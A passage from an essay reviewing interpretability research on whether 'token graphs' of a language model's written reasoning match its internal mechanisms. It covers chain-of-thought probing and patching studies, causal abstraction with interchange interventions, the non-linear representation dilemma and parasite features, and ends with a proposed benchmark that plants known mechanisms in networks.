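These examples are some of the successful cases. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they describe their examples as a biased sample that shows only that certain mechanisms exist. The examples therefore don't show how often token graphs and internal mechanisms disagree.

Frozen attention is probably the most serious limitation for comparisons with token graphs. Every arrow between different positions depends on where the network attends, but the method traces only the information that attention moves, not why attention moves it. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt". Their graph shows that the model predicts "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier, but not that the model attended to that word because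 "Aunt" came just before it. On a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, the graph led from option B to the answer "B" but did not show how the model recognised 1945 as the right year.

Error nodes can also hide the computation. When Ameisen and colleagues gave the model a request with scrambled capital letters, almost every node at the scrambled tokens was an error node, so they couldn't trace why the model refused. The graphs also show only active features by default, so if one feature matters because it keeps another inactive, the inactive feature will be missing.

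Interventions don't fully make up for these weaknesses. Lindsey and colleagues' procedure holds features fixed up to a chosen layer, so effects before that layer automatically agree with the graph's direct arrows. For this reason, they rely mainly on changes in the model's output. A successful intervention confirms that the features matter, but it doesn't establish that the proposed internal explanation is the only one that fits.

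### When a value appears in a chain of arithmetic

Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, studied a setting where the token graph and the internal mechanism are much easier to compare. They gave models three worked examples followed by a short system of equations, such as "A=1+B, B=2+3, A=?". The models wrote out the steps in a fixed form that included "B=5", then "A=1+5", then "A=6".

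The team trained a separate linear probe for every combination of token position, layer and variable, using 10,000 problems for training and 2,000 for testing. No sum appeared in both sets. They then looked for the earliest position where a probe was more than 90% accurate. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on problems like the example:

| Value | Best accuracy before the chain | First exceeded 90% |
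|---|---|---|
| B, which needs one sum | 50.5% | as the model wrote "B=5" |
| A, which needs two | 17.9% | as the model wrote "A=6" |

All nine models tested, with 3 to 34 billion parameters, showed the same pattern. On three-step problems, each value again became readable around the point where the model wrote it. Values stated in the problem, such as "B=2", were readable from the start.

The probes' poor results earlier on are more informative than their late successes. The network's last step is a linear readout of the hidden state, so if the model is about to write "5", a linear probe at that position should be able to find a 5. The early failures, however, show only that the value wasn't present in a linear form at any single position. The 50.5% for B also means that the model had partly worked out the easier sum while reading the question. In the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, that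 figure was 67.4%, so larger models may compute more before they start writing.

Kudo and colleagues used activation patching to test whether the model's answer came from the question or from its chain of thought. They ran the model on two problems of the same form and copied hidden states from one run into the other, one equation and four layers at a time. They left the rest of the text unchanged and checked whether the next digit changed to the one for the other problem. Copying states from the chain of thought often changed the final answer, but copying them from the question had little effect.

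The patches also revealed which steps in the chain mattered. The "5" in "A=1+5" depended on the hidden states at "B=5" but not on those at "B=2+3" in the line before. If the model had been repeating the sum, the earlier equation should have mattered. It seems instead to have taken the result from the place where it had just written it. In this case, the token graph and the internal one agree closely:

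B=2+3 → B=5 → A=1+5 → A=6

The researchers held the text of the chain fixed, so they measured only the question's direct effect on the answer. The question's total effect is large, because the model copies equations from the question into the chain. Kudo and colleagues explicitly leave aside how the question shapes the chain, so their conclusion that the chain is faithful applies only to the relation between the written steps and the answer.

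In another experiment from the paper, the same Qwen model wrote only the final answer and was still right 77.8% of the time. So it could usually have solved the problem without written steps, but it used them when they were there. Tests that delete the steps and check whether the answer stays the same would not detect that use.

The match may be this close only because the task is so simple. Every problem used single digits, the steps followed the format of the worked examples, and each written number had an obvious role. A patch also copies everything in a hidden state, including the token's identity, so part of its effect may be similar to that of editing the written digit. Kudo and colleagues acknowledge that the range of tasks is narrow and that the hidden states mix different kinds of information.

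### How far ahead the hidden states reach

If a model worked out its answer before it began to write, the arrows from the steps to the answer would be misleading on a much larger scale than in the rhyming couplet. In *No Global Plan in Chain-of-Thought*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for signs that models do this in 12 kinds of task, using the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model they had trained on the tasks with reinforcement learning.

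Xu and colleagues' probe, Tele-Lens, compresses a hidden state to 256 numbers, expands it again, and passes the result through the model's output matrix. A nonlinear step makes it more flexible than a linear probe. They trained versions of it to predict the final answer, the next few tokens and the length of the reasoning.

In one task, the model had to decide whether a certain digit appears an odd or even number of times in a list. The probe's probability for the right answer stayed close to chance (50%) until the model had counted the last digit, then jumped to 97% for the 7-billion-parameter model and 94% for the larger one. In another task, the model had to decide whether two points lie on the same loop, and the answer became readable only once the model had written out a complete path or loop.

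These results fit the theorems about fixed depth and are evidence against a precomputed answer, but the model could still have tracked intermediate results in its hidden states. Someone counting through the list would know the exact total so far and still not know whether the final count would be odd or even, because the next digit could change it.

On questions about general knowledge and common sense, the probe often did better than chance within the first five tokens. Xu and colleagues call this early signal a vague "gist" of the answer. On almost every task, the probe was less accurate than the answers the model gave when it skipped the reasoning, so the gist probably didn't come from a complete hidden argument.

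The early signal was still useful for deciding when to skip the reasoning. When its confidence was very high, the team made Qwen3-32B answer directly. This happened for 16.2% of the common-sense questions, none of the odd-or-even ones, and 2.8% of questions overall. Because the model skipped its reasoning so rarely, it is not very impressive that average accuracy across all tasks fell by only 0.03 percentage points. But the difference between the two kinds of question supports Datta and colleagues' finding that some kinds of answer settle early while mathematical ones usually don't.

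The probes for upcoming words also worked best at short range. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the correct token was among the probe's top five guesses more than half the time for the next two tokens. Accuracy generally declined after that, though it lasted longer on tasks where the reasoning follows a regular pattern. Predictions of the total length of the reasoning were mostly poor. They were good on the counting task, but there the length depends on the length of the list, which is already in the prompt.

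This finding is compatible with the planned rhyme because the model can recall words that rhyme with "grab it" in a single pass and needs them within a few words, whereas it has to do a long count before the answer is available. Xu and colleagues' main results also come from probes, not from interventions on hidden states, so they show only what Tele-Lens could decode at each point and would have missed a plan in any other form.

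A token graph is therefore most likely to match the internal mechanism when each step needs the result of the one before, as in Kudo and colleagues' equations. When the model can answer a question from memory, the arrows from its written steps to its answer are less likely to match that mechanism.

### Graphs of concepts

A graph's nodes can also be concepts, which might avoid some of the difficulties with individual words. Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs*, built such graphs for three models. The models diagnosed diseases from descriptions of symptoms, classified film reviews as positive or negative, and chose the better of two replies to a question.

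The model under study first classifies a set of texts, then proposes concepts that distinguish the classes, such as sensitivity to light. It labels each text with the classes that each concept supports. For "I feel a strong headache that gets worse in the light", it might label the sensitivity to light as evidence for migraine. The model then rewrites the text to add or remove one such link, changing as little else as possible. Repeating this step produces chains of altered texts. An existing causal discovery algorithm then builds a graph from the labels.

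No correct graph is known to compare the result with, so Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues tested whether a node's parents in the graph predict its value. They trained a simple statistical model on the parents and compared it with models trained on other sets of concepts that didn't include all the parents. The model trained on the parents did better than the average alternative for every language model and task. For Gemini 2 Flash, it predicted the diagnosis correctly 67% of the time, compared with 61% for the alternatives and 33% for guessing. The graphs also stopped changing as the procedure added more texts.

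These tests compare the graph with more labels from the same model, not with its hidden states. They show that the labels are related fairly stably to each other and to the prediction, but not that the model computes the concepts when it makes a diagnosis. The model labels sensitivity to light in response to a separate prompt, and the addition example is a reason not to assume that what a model reports when asked is what it used. In these tests, the parents also failed to predict a third of Gemini's diagnoses. Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors in the model's labels can carry through to the graph, and that they tested only immediate parents, not longer chains.

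Comparing the graph with the internal mechanism would require finding the representation of sensitivity to light in the hidden states during a diagnosis, changing it, and checking whether the diagnosis changes as the graph predicts. The method also assumes that the text can affect the prediction only through the concepts. If a model went straight from a particular word to "migraine", as Claude 3.5 Haiku partly went from "Dallas" to "Austin", the graph could not represent the shortcut and might attribute its effect to a concept instead.

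## What evidence would tell mechanism from co-occurrence

A correlation between two tokens, an edit that changes the answer and a successful change to a hidden state can each support an arrow in a token graph, but they rule out different alternative explanations. For example, three networks can all add 3 and 4, write "7" and answer "14", but reach that answer differently. Network 1 doubles the written step by column addition, Network 2 does not use the step and works from the question, and Network 3 looks up the step in a memorised list of doubles.

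| Evidence | What it excludes | What could still be true |
|---|---|---|
| Across many replies, the answer is twice the step | A coincidence | Network 2, where both numbers come from the question |
| The answer varies with the step when everything before the step is the same | A common cause in the earlier text | Network 3 |
| Forcing the step to "9" changes the answer to 18 | Network 2, even if the step never varies by itself | Network 3 |
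| Removing the carried digit changes the answer from 14 to 4 | An ordinary memorised list | Network 3, if the change only happened to take ten off the answer |
| The token graph correctly predicts the results of new changes to hidden states | A graph that fits only the response to edited text | Network 1 or Network 3, which take the answer from the same place |

The second row applies only to networks that sometimes write a wrong step, which these three never do.

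A token graph has no nodes for hidden states, but it does imply where the answer comes from. Imagine a variant of Network 2 that works out the answer from the question at the position of the written step, whatever word is there. Forcing the step to "9" leaves the answer at 14, so a graph based on text edits has no arrow from the step to the answer. If a researcher then runs the network on "Add 2 and 3, then double the result" and copies the hidden states at the step's position into the original run, the answer changes to 10, although anyone relying on the graph would have expected no change.

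Networks 1 and 3 would also answer 10 after this swap, since both take the answer from the step. A token graph that passes such tests has the right routes, but it doesn't show what arithmetic the network does along them. The tests also need swaps that weren't used to draw the graph, since a graph will agree with the results it was drawn from whether or not it is right about anything else.

### Testing a simple model against a network

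To distinguish column addition from a memorised list, researchers need a hypothesis that includes internal steps. Causal abstraction is a way to test such a hypothesis. Researchers write a simple causal model of the task and specify which hidden state in the network should hold each intermediate value. The simple model is a causal abstraction of the network if changing a hidden state affects the network's answer in the same way that changing the matching value affects the simple model's answer.

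Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, tested this with interchange interventions, which are activation patches whose results the simple model predicts in advance. Their example is a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. Suppose the simple model first computes P = x + y and then adds z. It gives 6 for the inputs 1, 2 and 3, and 15 for 4, 5 and 6. Combining P from the second calculation with z from the first gives 9 + 3 = 12. If a hidden state in the network holds P, copying that state from the second run into the first should therefore make the network answer 12. The answer would stay at 6 if the state played no part, and would be 15 if it held the final total.

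One swap isn't enough to show that the network adds x and y first, because a network that first added y and z would also give 1 + (5 + 6) = 12. Using 4, 6 and 9 as the second set of inputs distinguishes the two. A network that adds x and y first would then give 10 + 3 = 13, while one that adds y and z first would give 1 + 15 = 16.

In general, if N is the network, A is the simple model and h is the hidden state matched with P, the test is whether

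N(base input, with h from the source input) = A(base input, with P from the source input)

for every pair of inputs. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of pairs for which the two sides agree. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses this share as the degree to which the simple model faithfully abstracts the network. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) applied the same measure to GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, after training it to add three numbers, and looked for partial sums layer by layer.

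Even with a perfect score, the network may not have computed x + y by the layer in question. A hidden state that held x and y separately would also pass every swap if later layers added them. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) argues more generally that agreement under interventions doesn't determine where the network represents each variable, so a further condition has to assign each variable its own part of the network.

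Finding that part is difficult because a value may be spread over many neurons. A method called distributed alignment search looks for it by rotating the hidden state. With R as the rotation matrix, the swap is

new state = R⁻¹ × (first k entries of R × source state, remaining entries of R × base state)

Gradient descent adjusts R until as many swaps as possible give the answer the simple model predicts. The search therefore uses the hypothesis's predictions to find evidence for it, and most doubts about causal abstraction come from this step.

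### A network that learned causal models from text

Interventions on hidden states can also test Pearl's claim that networks trained to predict passively collected data, such as text, can't get beyond associations. Butkus and Kriegeskorte (2025), in *Causal Discovery and Inference through Next-Token Prediction*, reply that a network can still learn about interventions passively, because text describes them. Their example is Alice in Wonderland, who shrinks after drinking from a bottle and then works out what she could do if a cake made her larger or smaller.

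They presented the work at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. A shorter version for a neuroscience conference describes how they created 59,049 causal models, each with four variables that follow the equation

Vⱼ = Uⱼ + wⱼⱼ + sum over i < j of wᵢⱼ × Vᵢ

Here Uⱼ is a small amount of random noise, wⱼⱼ is a constant, and wᵢⱼ is the effect of Vᵢ on Vⱼ. Each model has ten of these weights, each −1, 0 or 1, which gives 3¹⁰ combinations.

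The training text was in an artificial language with two kinds of string. Each string began with a marker for its kind, followed by a four-letter code that identified one of the causal models. A data string then listed up to two interventions and a noisy sample of the resulting values. An inference string listed one or two observations and up to two interventions, followed by the exact mean and standard deviation that each variable would have had. For example, suppose V₂ = V₁ + U₂, and V₁ was 2.0 and V₂ was 2.1. The noise term U₂ must have been 0.1, so if V₁ had been −1.0, V₂ would have been −0.9.

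Butkus and Kriegeskorte trained a 12-layer transformer with the ordinary next-token loss, for 300 rounds of about 1.2 million strings. For 1,000 randomly chosen causal models, it saw only data strings. They then tested it on 10,000 counterfactual questions and compared its predicted means with the exact ones:

| Strings seen in training | Average error of the network | Average error of always guessing the overall mean |
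|---|---|---|
| Data and inference | 0.017 | 2.340 |
| Data only | 0.016 | 2.237 |

The network had never seen the answers for the 1,000 causal models, so it can't have memorised them. Butkus and Kriegeskorte conclude that it combined the structure it had learned for each causal model with a general method of counterfactual inference.

To test whether the network represented that structure, they trained linear probes to predict each of the ten weights from the hidden states at the last letter of the code. Guessing would be right a third of the time. On causal models that the probes hadn't seen, accuracy was close to chance in the first two layers and rose from there. By layer 7 it was 100% for the constant in the equation for V₁ and 76% for the effect of V₁ on V₂, but for the constant in the equation for V₄ it never exceeded 50%. The network's answers were almost exact, so it must have held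 the remaining information in a form or at a position that these probes missed.

The network does not need the weights to predict the next token at this position, because in an inference string that token is just a marker that introduces an observation. Later positions do need the weights and can retrieve them through attention. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) studies this more generally and identifies which components of the training signal produce such features.

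Finally, Butkus and Kriegeskorte edited the representation. They gave the network a question about a causal model in which V₁ had no direct effect on V₂. Without changing the text, they used gradient descent to change the hidden state at layer 3 until the probe read the weight of that effect as 1 instead of 0. The network's predicted means for the four variables then matched the correct answers for a causal model that included the effect.

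This edit is much better evidence than the probes alone, because it shows that the network's answers can depend on the represented structure in the way the equations require. But the short version describes only one such edit, and the probe for that weight was only 40% accurate at layer 3. Unless the two results number the layers differently, the edit worked surprisingly well. It would be worth repeating on many weights and questions.

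In the experiment, the network was trained only to predict accurately, yet it learned to represent causal models and compute with them. We therefore can't conclude that a token graph shows only co-occurrence just because the network learned from statistics.

A token graph might still not have shown the mechanism. The strings listed the variables in varying order, and in one printed example the value of V₄ comes before the value of V₁. In these causal models V₁ can affect V₄ but V₄ can't affect V₁, so an arrow from the earlier written value to the later one would point the wrong way.

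Large language models also learn from text in which causal structure is harder to identify. In the artificial language, a marker identified every intervention, every causal model had the same simple form, and most came with exact answers to counterfactual questions. Ordinary prose rarely distinguishes what someone did from what they observed, and it often leaves out causes that events share. A large model may learn causal structure where the text makes it easy and rely on association elsewhere.

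*Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) tests the narrower question of whether such results depend on a lucky training run, using 45 two-layer transformers trained on data with a known hidden common cause. Once a variable's cause was known, the transformers' predictions of that variable no longer depended on the other variables with the same cause, even in contexts held out of training. Small networks therefore seem to learn this kind of structure fairly reliably, though the data were again artificial.

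### Many explanations of one network

Butkus and Kriegeskorte knew which causal models had produced their text, so they knew what to look for in the network. With an ordinary language model, researchers have to guess the simple model, and several guesses may pass the same tests.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for every possible explanation of a very small network with two hidden layers of three neurons. The network computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. There are many ways to build XOR from simpler operations. For example, one can check that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true, or check whether the first is true without the second or the second without the first.

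The team first searched for circuits, parts of the network that compute XOR correctly when everything else is removed. They found 85, and each had on average about 536 interpretations as logic gates that were consistent with its neurons' activity. They then started from two formulas for XOR and tested them against the network using interchange interventions. Both formulas fitted perfectly, and together they had 159 mappings onto the neurons.

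When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from formulas. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one mapping. The number of explanations fell when the network had to compute several logic gates at once, at least up to four gates, possibly because it then had less unused capacity.

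Rival explanations can fit XOR unusually easily because it has only four possible inputs, apart from the small amount of noise the team added. A wrong explanation of a network that adds two-digit numbers could fail on thousands of inputs. But Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models should explain why.

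They also ask whether an explanation has to be unique, since one that predicts the network's behaviour or helps people control it may be good enough. For token graphs, uniqueness matters less than it may seem. Networks 1 and 3 give incompatible explanations of "14", but in both the answer comes from the written step. If every explanation that passes the tests includes the same arrow, researchers can accept that arrow without settling the rest. If the explanations differ on an arrow, as Networks 1 and 2 do, researchers know which intervention to try next. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that how well an explanation fits a model is well defined, so researchers should be able to compare explanations even when several remain.

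### When the mapping does the work

The tests have a more serious problem if any explanation can pass them. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that this happens when researchers allow any reversible mapping between hidden states and the simple model's variables. Under the paper's assumptions, every algorithm that solves a task is then an abstraction of every network that solves it.

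The most important assumption is that different inputs always produce different hidden states. A sufficiently complicated mapping can then recover the input from the hidden state, compute the simple model's answer after the swap, and output a new hidden state that makes the network produce that answer. The swap succeeds every time, but the mapping performs the computation.

The team showed that this can happen in practice, using sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". Their simple model chooses the name from the order in which the names appear. With a complicated enough mapping, this simple model fitted language models with random weights almost perfectly. It also fitted two small models that never learned the task. In a 410-million-parameter model, the most complicated mapping gave a nearly perfect fit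 throughout training, even though the model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 steps. Linear mappings came close to a perfect fit only when the model was fully trained.

One reply is to allow only simple mappings, such as rotations. This works if networks store the relevant values in a simple form, but there is growing evidence that they don't always, and the restriction would then miss real mechanisms. Another reply is to test the mapping on new material. The team's complicated mapping failed when the test sentences used different names from the training sentences, which suggests that it had learned facts about particular names.

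Simple mappings can mislead too. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, prove that linear mappings can pass the test by connecting two parts of a hidden state that the network itself doesn't connect. Under stricter conditions, the same is true of rotations. Suppose one number in the hidden state, d, is 1 when an addition involves a carry and −1 when it doesn't. Another number, s, is normally 0, and lowering it to −2 takes ten off the answer. The network never uses d to set s. A researcher now describes the same state with two new numbers:

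u = d and v = s − d

In an addition with a carry, u is 1 and v is −1. The researcher replaces u with the −1 from an addition without a carry and keeps v. Converting back to d and s gives d = −1 and s = v + u = −2, so the answer falls by ten, as it would if the network had lost the carried digit.

An intervention can change a model's answer as expected without showing that the model uses the directions it changes. *MIB* proposed that language models might use a carry variable in two-digit addition, but rotations failed to find one in Llama 3.1 8B. *Parasite Features* used a slightly more flexible linear mapping and got swaps that behaved like changes to a carry. For example, 18 + 11 has no carry, so swapping its carry value into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. But after the two directions that the mapping used were removed, the model still added correctly 98.8% of the time,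 compared with 99.1% before. This suggests that the model didn't need those directions to add, though networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

They also compared the direction that separates the inputs with the direction that changes the output. For a real feature, such as whether a noun is singular or plural, the direction that separates the inputs also changes the verb. In the carry example, the two directions were at right angles. The team could also use the difference between carrying and not carrying to change the answer by numbers other than ten, which no theory of addition would predict.

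This mapping's swaps also worked on additions that hadn't been used to fit it, so testing on new examples didn't expose it. Researchers therefore need new kinds of intervention as well as new examples. They can remove the supposed variable, try to connect it to an effect it shouldn't have, or apply the same method to a network with random weights. Where the fit is only partial, *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) proposes sorting the inputs into groups within which swaps work, so researchers can see which inputs the simple model explains and improve it for the rest.

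The problem is less severe for token graphs, because their nodes already have positions in the text. To test an arrow from a step to an answer, a researcher can copy the complete hidden states at the step's position without fitting a mapping. This reveals less about what those states contain, but the question is only whether the answer depends on them.

### Planting a mechanism

A direct test of token graphs would use networks whose mechanism is known in advance. Existing studies do only part of this. Math and Lienhart tested TRACE on synthetic sequences with known causes, but those were causes in the process that generated the data. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) similarly uses a forecasting transformer to recover the causal graph of its data. *A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction* (2024) comes closer, because it derives a causal graph over input tokens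 from a GPT model's attention and tests it in controlled environments, but knowing how the environment works doesn't establish how the network works.

*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a way to plant the mechanism by performing interchange interventions during training and adjusting the weights when the network's answer differs from the simple model's. A team could use this method to train several networks on the add-and-double questions. Some would take the answer from the written step, others would take it from the question, and a third group would work from the question at the step's position. All of them should write the same text in response to the same ordinary questions. The team would then have to confirm the mechanisms with interventions it hadn't used in training, including removing the planted variable, because a network might have learned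 to match the simple model under the training interventions while using a different mechanism on ordinary questions.

A second team would draw the token graphs without knowing which network was which. It could use attribution scores, resampling or any other method, but would have to fix its thresholds before seeing the planted mechanisms. It would then use each graph to predict which new interventions would change the answer.

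The comparison should include a graph based only on co-occurrence in the transcripts. Since the networks write identical text, this graph would be the same for all of them. If half the networks take the answer from the step and half don't, the graph must be wrong about that arrow for half of them. A method that does better has detected something about the networks that isn't in their ordinary text. If a token graph predicts 90% of the interventions correctly and the co-occurrence graph predicts 60%, the token graph has achieved (0.9 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.6), or 75%, of the possible improvement.

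Controls like this can change the conclusion. *Prediction Bottlenecks Don't Discover Causal Structure (But Here's What They Actually Do)* examined a network trained only to predict the next step of a sequence. Multiplying two of its weight matrices seemed to reveal which series helped predict which others, but the controls supported only a narrow version of that finding.

The test should also include cases known to cause trouble for token graphs. Some networks could combine a direct route from the question with a route through the step, as Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to do with Dallas and Austin. Others could write the same result twice, so that removing just one copy has no effect. Token graphs have no node for the carried digit, so they can't distinguish column addition from a memorised list. The test shouldn't penalise them for this, but it shouldn't credit them with identifying the arithmetic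 either.

If the methods did well on these networks, the next step would be to plant similar mechanisms in a language model already trained on ordinary text. Butkus and Kriegeskorte's network would be a useful intermediate case. Nobody chose its mechanism, but researchers know the causal models behind every string it was trained on and can edit its representation of them.
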